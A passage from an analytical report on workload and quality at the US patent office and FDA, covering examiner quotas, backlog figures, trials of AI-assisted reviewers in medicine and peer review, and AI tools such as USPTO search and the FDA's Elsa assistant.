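Its evidence that examiners have enough time is less convincing. More than 45% of examiners beat their output goal by over 3% in fiscal 2023, but examiners who put output first would probably meet their goals even if they were short of time, and some say they manage it by working unpaid hours.

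The office also pointed out that it had given examiners about 9% more time per application after a review in 2019. The share of checked decisions with an error fell from 22.5% in fiscal 2020 to 16.5% in fiscal 2023. Examiners already had the extra time at the start of fiscal 2020, so a comparison with fiscal 2019 would have been more informative. The decline might be a delayed effect of the extra time, but the office also changed its performance ratings and training over the same period.

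Finally, the office cited surveys of frequent applicants and their lawyers, in which respondents who rated examination good or excellent outnumbered those who rated it poor by six to one. But applicants have little reason to complain about a patent they should not have received, and their competitors might rate examination lower.

### Tighter quotas

In October 2025, the USPTO changed how it judges patent examiners (*The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community*, 2025).

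| Rule | Before | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Output needed for a satisfactory rating | 95% of goal | 100% of goal |
| Output goal at GS-15, the highest grade, relative to GS-12 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Time credited for interviews with applicants | One hour for each interview | One hour per application or continued examination, unless a supervisor approves more |
| Weight in rating: output, quality, handling cases on time | 30%, 30%, 30% | 40%, 40%, 10% |
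| In-depth reviews by a supervisor | At least 2 a quarter | At least 4 a quarter |

An examiner officially allotted 20 hours per application could spend about 21 and still meet the old minimum. The new minimum removes that extra hour, which by Frakes and Wasserman's estimates would raise the examiner's grant rate by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. Examiners who already exceeded their goals may not have noticed the change, except at GS-15, where the higher goal removes about an hour from an application that would get 20 hours at GS-12.

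The office tightened its quality checks at the same time, reviewing 16 decisions per examiner each year instead of eight. If it kept the same formula and limit, an average examiner with errors in all the reviewed decisions would now fail, but one with errors in nine of the 16 could still pass. Supervisors also have to check every first decision by senior examiners before it goes out, which could catch some rushed work if the supervisors are not rushed themselves.

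In early data, the share of finished applications that the office allowed fell from 81.9% in the nine months before the change to 78.5% in the eight months after it (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026, *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means*). A shortage of time would be expected to raise that share.

This is weak evidence that the quota did no harm. The additional checks may have discouraged doubtful grants, and other policies changed too. Hurried examiners can also write poor rejections, as Frakes and Wasserman found near deadlines. Many decisions in the first months rested on work done before October, although the allowance rate was still only 77 to 80% in 2026. Datta and Shinbashi call the results preliminary, and an allowance rate doesn't measure whether the office refused the right applications.

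### A smaller backlog

The backlog grew from 576,103 applications in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to USPTO. By April 6, 2026, it had fallen 7% to 776,995. USPTO said it had also exceeded all its quality targets for the fiscal year.

The new quotas can explain only a small part of this decline. Squires told Congress that the backlog was 788,229 at the end of September 2025, so about four-fifths of the decline came before the quotas took effect. The office expected faster progress in the second half of the fiscal year, which is usually its most productive. To reach its goal of about 688,000 by the end of September 2026, it would have had to cut the backlog by more in six months than it had in the previous 15. The backlog of design patents, which protect how a product looks, was 62,166 on May 18, 2026, down 28% from January 2025, according to USPTO's *Strong progress continues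 on design patent examination* (2026).

A backlog can shrink while decisions get better, get worse or stay the same. If an office cuts the average review from 20 hours to 18, it can complete 11% more reviews. It could also do this by hiring 11% more examiners and keeping reviews at 20 hours. The backlog would fall equally fast either way, but only the shorter reviews would make examiners more likely to miss prior art. The patent office was both hiring and raising its quotas, so it is impossible to tell from the total backlog how much of the fall came from each.

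The official backlog also counts only applications still waiting for a first decision, so a hasty rejection removes an application from the count even if the applicant then pays for another round of review. Law360 reported a sharp rise in requests for another round. This could mean that some of the work has moved to a later stage, or that examiners are working faster but just as well, since more first decisions lead to more second rounds.

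The average wait for a first decision has not yet fallen. It was 20.5 months in January 2025 and, by Kappos's figure, 20.8 months in fiscal 2026 through July. This is not necessarily a failure, because the office has been clearing its oldest applications. If the average covers the applications examined in a period, a first decision on a three-year-old application raises it.

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the office was asked whether it had sacrificed quality to cut the backlog, according to Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls*. In November, GAO warned in a second audit, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, that the effort to reduce the backlog was putting quality and examiner retention at risk. Heavier workloads may have led more examiners to leave, according to MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention*.

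Losing senior examiners could undo much of the progress on the backlog. Output goals rise with grade, so the office needs about two recruits to replace one senior examiner who quits. Another senior examiner also has to check the recruits' work. Pushing experienced staff harder can shrink the backlog for a year or two, then make it grow again if some of them quit.

### Staff cuts and priority vouchers at the FDA

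In March 2025, the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA and said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers. But reviewers depend on other staff to arrange meetings, settle policy questions and run their computer systems. If those people leave, reviewer workload can rise even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

The FDA missed at least one deadline soon afterwards. In June 2025, the drug company KalVista said the agency would not decide on its drug for hereditary swelling attacks by the due date because of a heavy workload and limited resources, according to what the agency had told it. The FDA approved the drug a few weeks later, a short delay for patients. That may still have been better than approving the drug on time with the review unfinished, given the safety record of drugs approved just before a deadline. One case cannot show whether the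 staff cuts made missed deadlines more common. Meeting every deadline would not be entirely reassuring either, since reviewers can do that by rushing.

In June 2025, the FDA also announced national priority vouchers, under which it aims to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Companies can qualify by serving a national priority, such as making a drug in the United States. They must submit the manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, which a team of specialists then reviews together. The FDA can take longer if the application is incomplete.

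A two-month review can still be thorough if the work can be divided, since ten people can put in as many hours in one month as one person does in ten. However, a short review leaves less time to ask the company for another analysis or to consult outside experts, and it may take reviewers away from other drugs. Officials who have publicly named a drug a national priority may also find it awkward to reject it.

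The FDA granted the first nine vouchers in October 2025 and made its first approval under the program in December, for Augmentin XR. It had originally approved this antibiotic in 2002, and a company planned to make it in the United States. Because the FDA already had more than two decades of experience with the drug, the quick decision is weak evidence of how well reviewers can judge a new one in two months. Safety problems with new drugs could take years to appear.

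## Controlled trials of reviewers helped by AI

An office that can't hire enough reviewers can give its existing reviewers an AI tool that does part of the work. It can rarely tell from its own records whether the tool helped, because offices tend to introduce new tools along with new quotas, staff and training. A controlled trial separates the tool's effect from those of other changes by comparing reviewers who have the tool with reviewers who don't, or the same reviewers with and without it. Most such trials are in medicine, where a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows which diagnosis was correct.

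### Searching for earlier inventions

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, used an experiment and observational data to study how people search for patent prior art with a machine-learning tool. They examined a weakness they called input incompleteness. The tool relies on text written by the applicant, so it has less information to search with if the applicant leaves out the usual words for an invention, perhaps on purpose.

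In that situation, the tool tended to return documents whose wording resembled the claims, which were not always the most relevant ones. For example, if an applicant describes a bicycle bell as a "manually actuated acoustic alert unit", a tool that matches wording might return car alarms and miss a 1950s patent that calls it a bell. Someone who knows bicycles would add "bell" to the search.

The tool was therefore more useful to experts in the field, because they could correct its bias and find the documents that mattered. It did little to make up for a lack of expertise. Skills suited to that generation of search technology also made the tool more useful.

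The experiment is mostly outdated, since a current language model would probably recognize a bell from its description. But applicants still write their own files, and some have a reason to hide information that would get them rejected. No one disguises a tumor to get it past software, so results from medicine may overstate how much AI helps in reviews where the applicant supplies the evidence.

### Sorting cases by risk

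The strongest evidence that AI can save reviewers' time without lowering accuracy comes from breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, as in most of Europe. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

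The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked the suspicious spots.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the cancers missed, counted as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table's counts of interval cancers are derived from the published rates.

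| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists helped by AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those working without it, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, also fell, but this could be due to chance. The data are compatible with 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers, so the trial met its goal of ruling out a 20% increase.

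Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Apart from chance, the rest were presumably cancers that a later screening would have caught or that would never have caused trouble. The 80.5% figure counts all of them as successes. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer (cancer that has not yet spread into surrounding tissue) did not increase, so many of the early diagnoses probably helped. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

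MASAI's sorting of mammograms by risk is its most important feature for an approval office. A second reader adds little when a mammogram is very unlikely to show cancer, so the trial used one reader for those mammograms and two for the highest-risk ones. The highest-risk cases accounted for about 12% of all readings, compared with 7% if every mammogram had been read twice.

An office could also use a tool to sort cases and keep its total review hours the same. Suppose 100 submissions contain 10 defects, reviewers have 1,000 hours, and finding a defect takes 10 hours on average, as in the search model used earlier. If each submission gets 10 hours, reviewers miss 3.7 defects. If the tool picks out 20 submissions that contain eight of the defects, reviewers can spend 30 hours on each of those and five hours on each of the other 80. They then miss 1.6 defects in total.

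Sorting can also cause reviewers to miss more defects. If the tool picked its 20 submissions at random, they would contain about two of the 10 defects, and reviewers would miss 5.0 overall, more than if they had treated every submission alike. In this example, the tool is worth using only if it puts at least five of the defects in the high-risk pile.

Sorting also affects how carefully people look. Readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare, according to a Harvard radiology professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). MASAI's designers tried to use this effect by showing radiologists the risk scores, hoping for fewer false alarms among low-risk mammograms and fewer missed cancers among high-risk ones. The drawback is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who isn't expecting to find anything.

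The MASAI trial measured workload by the number of readings rather than the time they took, and there is little sign that AI makes each reading faster. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. They were more accurate overall with AI, but there was no evidence of a difference in average reading time. With AI, they seemed to move faster through clearly normal cases and spent more time on regions that contained lesions. Most of the saving in MASAI therefore probably came from using fewer readers.

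MASAI also hid the software's marks until radiologists had read the mammogram themselves and turned them on, so the marks worked as a check on a judgment they had already formed. The software flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall all of these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 39%, so they clearly did not just obey the software.

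How an office uses AI may matter as much as which software it buys. Hernström and colleagues cite two other prospective studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to human reading in different ways raised detection by only 4 to 5%. Those studies also used different software, so the procedure may explain only part of the difference from Hernström's results.

### When the machine is wrong

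Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their explanation, which is that people with too many demands on their attention tend to stop watching whatever the machine seems to have covered. If that is right, overloaded reviewers should be especially prone to automation bias.

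In the best-known experiment on mammograms, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023; figures from Sánchez), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
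|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the advice was wrong. The gap overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it is measured against right advice, which presumably raised the scores in the first column, rather than against no advice. The answers also had no effect on anyone's health.

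People may be no more likely to accept wrong advice from an AI than from another person. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it hurt their accuracy about equally. An office that relies on senior colleagues' opinions therefore already has some of this problem without AI, but a single AI tool can give the same wrong advice to every reviewer.

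The damage also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the Dratsch experiment, it was wrong in 30% of the test cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same kinds of lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. After seeing its advice, pathologists were less accurate in 32 observations and more accurate in a larger number. Only 12 of the 32 losses met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer, or about one for every 10 wrong predictions.

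A tool that is rarely wrong can do more good than harm even if people sometimes accept its mistakes. Net benefit is the right standard for a diagnostic tool used on thousands of similar cases. It is less reassuring when a few wrongful approvals account for most of the harm, because the 2.3% could include them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure. Medical experts estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate from one side of a 25% cutoff to the side the AI's estimate was on. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assessments.

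That 7% was the same with and without time pressure, but the experts performed worse when hurried, so their errors seem to have been larger. This is partly good news for an approval office, where the size of an error usually matters less than whether it changes a decision to approve or reject. However, the numbers are small, and the study could only describe this difference, not test it statistically.

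### When the machine finds nothing

When an AI tool overlooks a defect, the reviewer has no advice to disagree with, as they would if the tool gave wrong advice. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib and colleagues had 10 British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers typically found 71% of these (about 10) on their own but only 39% (five or six) with the AI.

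This study is the closest we have to direct evidence that people stop looking where a machine has found nothing. It was small, and everyone read without AI first, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two rounds. The researchers also deliberately included cases that the AI got wrong, which made up nearly half of the set. Such cases would be much rarer in practice, but there is no obvious reason why readers would be more alert to them.

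Patent examiners would face the same problem. An examiner can read an old patent that a tool finds and decide whether it matters, but can check an empty result only by repeating the search. Because a grant is the default outcome at the patent office, an empty result pushes the decision toward approval.

Reviewers who routinely use AI may also get worse at finding problems without it. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI that flags possible growths on colonoscopy video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The examinations did not take longer. But in a study of four Polish centers by Budzyń and colleagues, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centers began using AI routinely.

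The Polish study covered only the three months before and after the tool was introduced and was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. If the tool did cause the fall, an office could not rely on its reviewers as a backup for long, because their skills would decline as they used the tool.

### Advice from chatbots

A chatbot often supplies a whole conclusion with reasons, whereas a mark on a mammogram points to something a radiologist can look at again. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also covers, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

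The doctors had access to an AI that diagnosed better than they did, but it barely improved their diagnoses. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation.

Later trials were more favorable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, which tested treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

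The extra time matters for an office that buys a chatbot to clear its backlog. Reviewers need time to read and weigh the chatbot's advice, and if the office has already cut their hours expecting to save time, they will read the advice without weighing it.

Faulty advice from a chatbot also does harm. Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some received a chatbot's ordinary suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. Doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot. Those given the planted errors reasoned less accurately, according to Sánchez. The training was plainly not enough to prevent this, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped at all.

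The same tool can both help and harm, according to the title of another study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Having the AI explain itself may not prevent the harm. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and should give bad advice less often. But it is no easier to tell which of their advice is bad, and it may be harder, since a reviewer who has found a hundred answers correct has little reason to check the next one.

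Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. That would explain why it helped more with mammograms and colonoscopies than with open-ended diagnosis, although no trial has tested the idea. If Sánchez is right, a patent examiner should gain more from a tool that finds documents than from one that judges whether an invention is obvious. Likewise, a drug reviewer should gain more from a list of abnormal liver tests than from a verdict on safety.

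### Feedback on peer reviews

Reviewers of scientific papers have a job more like a patent examiner's than a radiologist's, because they read a long file from someone who wants approval. At AI conferences, they are also badly overloaded. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose by 61% in 2025, to about 11,600. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at that year's conference with almost 45,000 reviews.

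About half of the reviews were eligible for feedback from an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately pointed out vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions already answered in the paper. Reviewers could ignore the feedback. Each review took the system about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe the typical reviewer, who changed nothing. Paper authors wrote 6% longer replies when their reviewer had been selected for feedback, and those reviewers wrote slightly longer responses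 to them.

It is much less clear that the decisions got better. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback could have improved the choice of papers without changing the acceptance rate much, but the trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

The system was also not designed to raise new points. It could make a reviewer explain an objection, but it would not point out a fatal flaw that the reviewer had overlooked in a proof. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can improve how reviewers explain their decisions, but it provides little evidence on whether AI helps them find defects they would otherwise miss. Clearer rejections might still save the patent office a round of argument with the applicant.

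The feedback also didn't save the reviewers any time, since revising a review is extra work. Those who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise than those who submitted close to it. This may be because organized people are more conscientious, or because reviewers who are short of time can't use help that requires more work.

### What happens to the saved time

Suppose a tool halves the time a review takes and finds 90% of defects, but reviewers stop looking for the rest. The search model gives a rough idea of whether that is an improvement. As before, 20 of 100 submissions are defective, and an unaided reviewer has 20 hours per submission. With the tool, checking its findings and writing the decision takes 10 hours. The office can cut the other 10 hours or let the reviewer use them to search for defects the tool missed. The last column repeats the calculation for a tool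 that finds only 70% of defects.

| Arrangement | Hours per submission | Defects missed, 90% tool | Defects missed, 70% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, full time | 20 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| No tool, hurried | 10 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Tool, saved time taken away | 10 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Tool, saved time used to search | 20 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Reviewers who never look beyond the 90% tool miss 2.0 defects, far fewer than the 7.4 a hurried reviewer misses but only slightly fewer than a reviewer with enough time misses. Reviewers who never look beyond the 70% tool miss many more than a reviewer with enough time.

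The tool has to find at least 86% of defects to match the unhurried reviewer if the office takes away the time it saves, but only 63% if reviewers use that time to search. A tool that finds between 63% and 86% of defects can therefore improve review or worsen it, depending on how the office uses the saved time.

Giving reviewers enough time to search doesn't guarantee that they will. If they caught only 39% of the defects missed by the tool that catches 90%, the same rate as the radiologists in the eye-tracking study, 1.2 defects would get through instead of 0.7. It should help to hide the tool's findings until reviewers have searched for themselves, as the MASAI trial did with its marks.

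The hours also help less if the tool and the reviewer miss the same kinds of defects. Suppose the defects that the 90% tool misses are all hard ones that take a person 50 hours to find on average. Another 10 hours of searching then cuts the number missed only from 2.0 to 1.6. Applicants could make this worse by learning what the tool misses and writing their files accordingly.

MASAI is encouraging because detection rose even though the time saved on readings did not go back into screening. AJMC quotes a statement in which Gommers suggested that radiologists could spend that time on other clinical work. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the trial had a control group, so the hospitals would have found out if the software had been worse than they thought.

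Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against records of more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases, according to Sánchez. In the example above, reviewers who relied on a tool that poor would miss about 13 of the 20 defects, nearly twice as many as hurried reviewers with no tool. An office could find out how good its own tool is only by having people search some submissions thoroughly without it, which would use up part of the time the tool saved.

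## AI tools in use at patent and drug offices

The US patent office began using AI search without knowing how well it worked, as hospitals did with the sepsis model. By July 2024 the office had spent about $71.5 million on its search tool but could not say whether the tool helped examiners, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025).

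### Search tools for patent examiners

AI affects a patent application before any examiner reads it. Each application gets codes for its subject matter, and software marks the codes that cover what the inventor claims. The patent office uses those marks to route the application and to set how many hours the examiner gets for it, so a wrong mark can leave the examiner too little time for a difficult application. Examiners can challenge a mark. The original plan for the software said that "less than X%" of documents should need a challenge, but nobody replaced the X with a number. Only 56% of the examiners who answered the inspector general's survey knew that AI did the marking.

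The examiner then searches for prior art. One AI feature, More Like This Document, looks for documents similar to one the examiner has already found. Another, Similarity Search, starts from a passage of the application, such as its abstract. Examiners have had both since 2022. In July 2025 the office made AI search mandatory for every application, as Squires told Congress. It has since added image search for design patents and three improved tools for Similarity Search.

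The inspector general found that the patent office counted how many examiners used the search tool but did not check whether their searches improved. One official said the office had defined success as releasing the tool. Among survey respondents who had used the features, 40% were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36% with Similarity Search. About four in five examiners did not complete the survey, so these figures may not represent them. The office has since updated the tools. It accepted the auditors' recommendations, including one to set measurable goals.

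Three months after the audit, the office made AI search mandatory, which removed the easiest way to evaluate it. The office could have first required AI search only for randomly chosen groups of examiners and compared their rejections and error rates with everyone else's.

Squires said AI has made the office less dependent on contractors and brought foreign prior art into the record more often, but gave no figures for either benefit. The second could be a real gain because examiners may have missed foreign documents before, though a document can enter the record without changing the decision.

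Patents that the appeal board later struck down would be a better test, since most of those cases relied on a document the examiner did not have. The office could run its tool on those applications and count how often the tool lists the missing document. The office would have to use cases decided after the tool was trained, because the tool may otherwise have learned the answer.

Similarity Search probably misses some of the same documents that examiners miss, because the office trains it partly on the citations in past patents, which leave out anything people failed to find. It returns patent documents, so an empty result is little evidence that no scientific paper had already described the invention.

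By September 2026 the USPTO had more than 20 AI capabilities, according to *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026). A chatbot called Scout had over 7,000 regular users, and another tool had summarized more than 100,000 applications for examiners. This wide use is some sign of progress, since officials had described the road to such tools as "rough and rocky" in *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (Washington Technology, 2025). But the office still mostly reports usage. Its chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, said it was looking at "adoption metrics and usage all the time", the kind of measure the inspector general had found inadequate 17 months earlier.

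Summaries are especially risky in patent work because a patent's scope depends on the exact wording of its claims, and a summary replaces that wording. The risk is small if the examiner goes on to read the claims, but an examiner who is short of time may read them less closely.

The office also plans to have AI help draft examiners' decisions. This could affect the balance between grants and rejections more than AI search does, because only rejections need written reasons. A drafting tool would make obviousness rejections easier to write, which might offset some of the pressure to grant. It would also make poor rejections easier to write, and each of those leads to another round of review.

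### The pilot that gave applicants search results

In October 2025, USPTO began a pilot called ASAP!, which sent AI search results to applicants who paid a fee to join. Before an examiner opened the application, the AI tool compared the application's text and subject codes with earlier documents and listed up to ten, most relevant first. According to USPTO, the applicant could ignore the list, rewrite the claims, ask for a delay, or withdraw the application and get some fees back. Examiners were to treat the listed documents like any others in the office's search files.

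Such a list could reduce reviewer workload without shortening any review. An applicant who withdraws a hopeless application saves an examiner about 20 hours. Narrowing an overbroad claim early might avoid a round of rejection and reply.

Few applicants joined the USPTO's ASAP! Search Pilot. The office first planned to accept at least 1,600 applications by April 20, 2026, and later raised the target to 3,200. By mid-April it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The office extended the pilot to June 1 to gather more information (USPTO, 2026), and the pilot has since closed.

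With 76 applications, only a very large effect would be detectable. If 10% of these applicants would have withdrawn anyway, the withdrawal rate would have to reach about 18% before chance became an unlikely explanation. The applicants also volunteered, so they may differ from others in their confidence or in how much they wanted to save on lawyers.

The office said it would study how applicants responded and whether it could send such lists on a larger scale. GAO found that for seven of 14 earlier pilots, the office did not evaluate outcomes to decide whether to expand them. The plan for this pilot does not include a measure of whether examiners made better decisions, and the office has posted no results on its page about the pilot.

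The design may explain the low interest, since applicants had to petition on the day they filed and pay for evidence against their own application. The list also went into the application's file, which becomes public if the application is published. S&P Global (2025) reported that patent attorneys had mixed reactions from the start, and that some worried greater efficiency would mean less transparency.

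The inspector general wanted the office to open its AI search features to the public, as it had said it would. The law requires the office to make its search systems available. Public access would let inventors drop bad ideas before filing and let competitors check patents that worry them. It would also let an applicant reword a draft until the tool stopped finding the closest documents. This would do little harm if examiners also searched in other ways, but more if they had come to rely on the tool.

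### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched its AI assistant, Elsa, on June 2, 2025, four weeks early (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule*). Elsa is a language model that staff can use to summarize and draft documents. The agency said it was using Elsa to speed up its reviews of clinical protocols, which are companies' plans for trials on patients. Elsa gained features over the following months, but staff still had to gather data and enter it by hand. Elsa therefore affects a decision only through what reviewers ask it and how they use its answers.

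When the FDA launched Elsa, its commissioner, Marty Makary, claimed the tool had been proven to help staff streamline their work, but the agency did not publish an evaluation to support this. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some staff found Elsa accurate and useful for daily tasks, while others said it could give wrong answers.

More serious complaints followed in July. CNN spoke with six current and former employees, three of whom had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three employees also said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One warned that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". Reviewers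 described similar problems to the news site STAT, including invented regulatory citations, according to Medical Economics.

The FDA gave inconsistent answers about whether Elsa can hallucinate, or make things up. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the agency said it can't. But The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reported that Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem and said Elsa was like many other language models in this respect. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported that Makary also acknowledged the problem and said staff did not have to use AI.

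The agency's own head of AI accepted that Elsa could make things up, so the anonymous accounts are credible enough to show that reviewers had to check its work. But a handful of anonymous accounts isn't enough to estimate an error rate. They also describe Elsa's first weeks, and later versions may well be better.

Checking an AI tool's output can use up most of the time the tool saves. Suppose Elsa summarizes 40 studies and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance that the whole summary is correct is about 13%. Checking all 40 studies at six minutes each takes four hours, so a reviewer who could have written the summary unaided in six hours saves at most two.

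Reviewers under time pressure may check only some of the studies. If two of the 40 summaries are wrong and a reviewer checks 10 at random, the reviewer has a 56% chance of missing both errors. An invented study is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing, but the reviewer has to read a real study to notice that Elsa has misdescribed it.

The FDA may gain more from AI after approval than before it. Walsh said that studies from Sentinel, the agency's system for monitoring the safety of products on the market, took at least three to four weeks to produce, and hoped that AI could deliver them in real time. If it does, the agency could catch some wrongful approvals sooner, and an error in one of these studies would be easier to correct than an error in an approval.

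### AI-written applications

Applicants can use AI too. In October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that AI was rapidly getting better at writing patent applications and that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred AI drafts to human ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. But attorneys judge an application by how well it serves the client, and one that serves the client well may have broader claims and more fallback positions, which would take an examiner longer to review.

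Patent filings rose by only 2% in fiscal 2025. Squires complained that some people file large numbers of spurious applications without paying fees or intending to pursue a patent, and called processing them a significant waste of resources. AI makes such filings easier to write, but Squires did not blame it for them.

AI could eventually increase filings by lowering the cost of drafting, which has discouraged applications much as a fee does. In the earlier example based on Caillaud and Duchêne's model, a weak application was worth $10,000 as long as examiners had enough time, so a cost of $20,000 kept weak applicants away. Suppose $2,000 of that goes to the office and $18,000 to lawyers. If AI cuts the lawyers' share to $6,000, applying costs $8,000 and weak applications become worthwhile.

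The office could prevent this by raising its own fee from $2,000 to just over $4,000. If it waited until its examiners were overloaded with weak applications, each weak application would be worth $40,000 and its fee would have to exceed $34,000.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) raised most patent fees by 7.5% in January 2025, with a further 2.5% for fees due early in the process, according to Wolf Greenfield's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025). Applicants also pay more as their lists of prior art pass 50, 100 and 200 documents. Charging by length makes sense when AI can add pages at almost no cost, but these increases are small compared with what a lawyer charges for a draft.

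Less is known about AI-written drug submissions. AI can write up a clinical trial faster, but the company still has to run the trial, which costs much more than writing it up. The number of drug applications should therefore rise less than the number of patent applications. Each drug application may get longer, though, because a company can ask AI for more analyses of the same trial data, and a reviewer may have to read them all.

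Submissions to scientific conferences can grow quickly when applying is cheap. Submissions to ICLR, the AI conference that tested feedback for reviewers, rose by 61% in one year. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get 38% less time. AI research was growing rapidly anyway, so writing tools can't explain all of the increase and may explain little of it. ICLR authors also paid no submission fee, whereas patent applicants pay the office and usually a lawyer.

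### Whether faster review can keep up

Faster review shortens waiting times only if submissions don't grow by nearly as much. In the earlier queue model, a reviewer could finish 10 submissions a month and received 9.5, so each decision took two months on average, including the wait. The table shows what happens if an AI tool raises the reviewer's capacity to 12 a month and applicants then use AI to submit more.

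| Rise in submissions | Mean time from submission to decision |
|---|---|
| None | 12 days |
| 10% | 20 days |
| 20% | 1.7 months |
| 25% | 8 months |
| 27% | Keeps growing |

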